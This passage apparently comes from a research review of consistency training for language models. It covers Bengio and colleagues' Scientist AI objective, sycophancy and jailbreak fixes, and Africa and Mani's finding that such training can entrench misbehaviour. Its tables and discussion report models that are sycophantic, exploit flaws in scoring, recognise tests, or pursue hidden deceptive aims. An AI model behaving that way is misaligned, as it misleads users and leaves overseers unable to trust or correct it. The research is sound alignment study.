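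The gains were slightly smaller on new wording. Phi-3.5 had trained on negations that began "it is not the case that". On negations that began "it is false that", the typical profit was 0.005, well above the near-zero figure for the familiar wording but far below the control's 0.126. All these questions came from templates, and nobody has tested whether the gains extend to ordinary prose.

A developer could also search for the groups that most need training. Dragonevskiy trained a small network to place bets when only half of the available bets could guarantee a profit. The network wasn't told which ones, but it learned to put 75% of its stakes on them. The model trained against this network became about as consistent as one trained against the best possible bets.

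Pres and colleagues hope that consistency training will transfer much more widely, just as instruction tuning teaches models to follow kinds of instructions they never saw in training. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the height triples are modest evidence for it.

### The Scientist AI objective

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose an objective that would require coherence over all questions at once. Their planned system, Scientist AI, centres on a Predictor that gives probabilities for statements in ordinary language without pursuing goals. Its training penalty *J* must satisfy

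*J*(*Q*) = 0 if *Q* = *P*, and *J*(*Q*) > 0 otherwise,

where *Q* stands for the Predictor's answers and *P* for the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a fixed prior and a fixed dataset. These all come from one joint distribution, so a Predictor with zero penalty would be globally coherent. It couldn't reach zero by answering 0.5 to everything, because *P* depends on the data. The anchor is part of the objective.

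The design also addresses the problem with the coffee authors. Its dataset records which author made a claim, and treats the claim's truth as a separate, unobserved statement. A component called the Explainer generates unobserved statements that might account for the data, including a statement about whether each claim someone has made is true. The Predictor can answer a question directly or average over these statements, and *J* penalises inconsistent probabilities among them.

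A direct answer must therefore match the average over the explanations. Potash tested this relation in current models. An explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion should violate the relation. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that *J* can't be used to check knowledge that the model never puts into words.

Bengio and colleagues state what *J* must achieve and prove results that depend on those requirements, but they haven't yet trained such a system. The exact posterior is too complex to compute. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier account of the idea, too relies on a neural network to approximate the average of all possible theories' predictions, weighted by each theory's probability. A real Predictor would also train on a limited sample of questions, so its coherence on other questions would again depend on how well it generalised.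 Averaging over explanations can't replace the training because, as Potash points out, a system that combined current models' judgments this way would inherit the inconsistencies that persist however one words the question.

### Training a model to ignore leading remarks

Most tests of consistency training have had a narrower aim, which is to stop irrelevant remarks from changing an answer. A sycophantic model, for example, tends to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. In 2024, Chua and colleagues introduced a method that uses the model's own answers to correct this. The model first answers a clean prompt, such as a request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. The developer then adds a remark from a user who thinks the answer is 14, and fine-tunes the model to repeat its original answer. If *y* is that answer, the loss is

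−Σ over the altered prompts *x* of log *p*(*y* | *x*),

as *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) sets out. Nobody has to supply the correct answer, 7.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan et al., 2025) compared this method of training on answers with training the model's internal activations on the altered prompt to match those on the clean prompt. The two reduced sycophancy by similar amounts. Training on answers protected better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful replies, but training on activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests.

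Either method copies the model's clean answer into other contexts, so the benefit depends on that answer being good. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when that answer is often bad. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in specific ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training to the resulting 108 models. The table shows how the two methods above changed the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points.

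| Behaviour | Training on activations | Training on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow harmful examples | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on misleading patterns in the data | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Sycophancy fell in 2 of the 20 runs that trained on activations and 7 of the 20 that trained on answers, though the difference could be due to chance. It fell in about a quarter of all runs with the other five methods, which train a model on answers it has selected, scored or revised itself.

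Africa and Mani attribute the conflict with Irpan and colleagues' results to the models each group started with. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were usually not sycophantic, while Africa and Mani's models often gave faulty answers even to clean prompts. Africa and Mani also suggest that agreeing with the user is a stable strategy, which pressure for consistency reinforces, while tricks for exploiting a scoring system vary from task to task and are easier to disrupt.

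Some of the improvements had little to do with consistency. Fine-tuning the models on their own most probable answers alone reduced exploitation of scoring flaws by 7.1 points, though it left sycophancy almost unchanged. The harm also depended on earlier training. Among the Llama models compared, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base versions but fell by 0.2 points in the versions already trained to follow instructions. The danger therefore seems greatest for developers who apply consistency training before instruction training.

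These results complicate Pres and colleagues' reply to the worry about empty or evasive answers. The researchers suggest training for consistency alongside ordinary objectives, or afterwards with a limit on how far the model may drift. Dragonevskiy's anchor supports the first option. A limit on drift would prevent a collapse to 0.5, but it would also preserve any faults the model already had.

Pres and colleagues also consider whether strong pressure for consistency could lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which might help it recognise tests and pursue hidden aims. They respond that this risk calls for tests of deception and awareness of being evaluated. They also argue that a model trained to describe its own behaviour accurately should be easier to oversee and might even report a deceptive intention. Africa and Mani expect deception to be a coherent strategy, like sycophancy,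 though they didn't test deceptive models. If they are right, consistency training could strengthen deception.

### When should answers differ?

A remark that a developer regards as a distraction may be relevant. In one of Africa and Mani's training pairs, a user asks what to do with a small emergency fund. In the altered version, the user adds that they are willing to take significant risks for higher returns, and the model learns to give the same advice. That may be right for emergency money. But a user's attitude to risk should usually affect financial advice, and a model trained on many such pairs might learn to ignore it.

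Different evidence should also lead to different answers, as it did for Ada and Baz after their coin tosses. Suppose one subagent has read a hostile letter from the regulator and gives the merger a 0.3 chance of closing, while another hasn't seen the letter and gives it 0.6. Penalising the difference would teach the model to discount the letter.

A weaker constraint still links the two answers. Suppose that, without the letter, the model considers a hostile letter and a friendly one equally likely. Its probability after a friendly letter must then be 0.9, so that 0.3 and 0.9 average to the 0.6 it gives without the letter. A developer could put all these questions into one training group and penalise only departures from that average. The Scientist AI objective would impose the same constraint, since the Predictor treats the context as evidence and takes all its conditional probabilities from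 one distribution.

Values can also legitimately differ. Pres and colleagues propose that users who state the same preferences should get consistent answers, and that when two groups' principles conflict, each group should get an answer that fits its own principles. They add that users should state these preferences themselves, so that the model doesn't guess them from characteristics such as ethnicity.

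A difference in role alone can justify different arguments, but not different beliefs. For example, an orchestrator might ask one instance to make the case for a merger and another to look for problems. Their arguments should differ, but if both have the same documents and the orchestrator asks each for the probability that the merger will close, they should give the same number, because an assigned role is not evidence about the merger.
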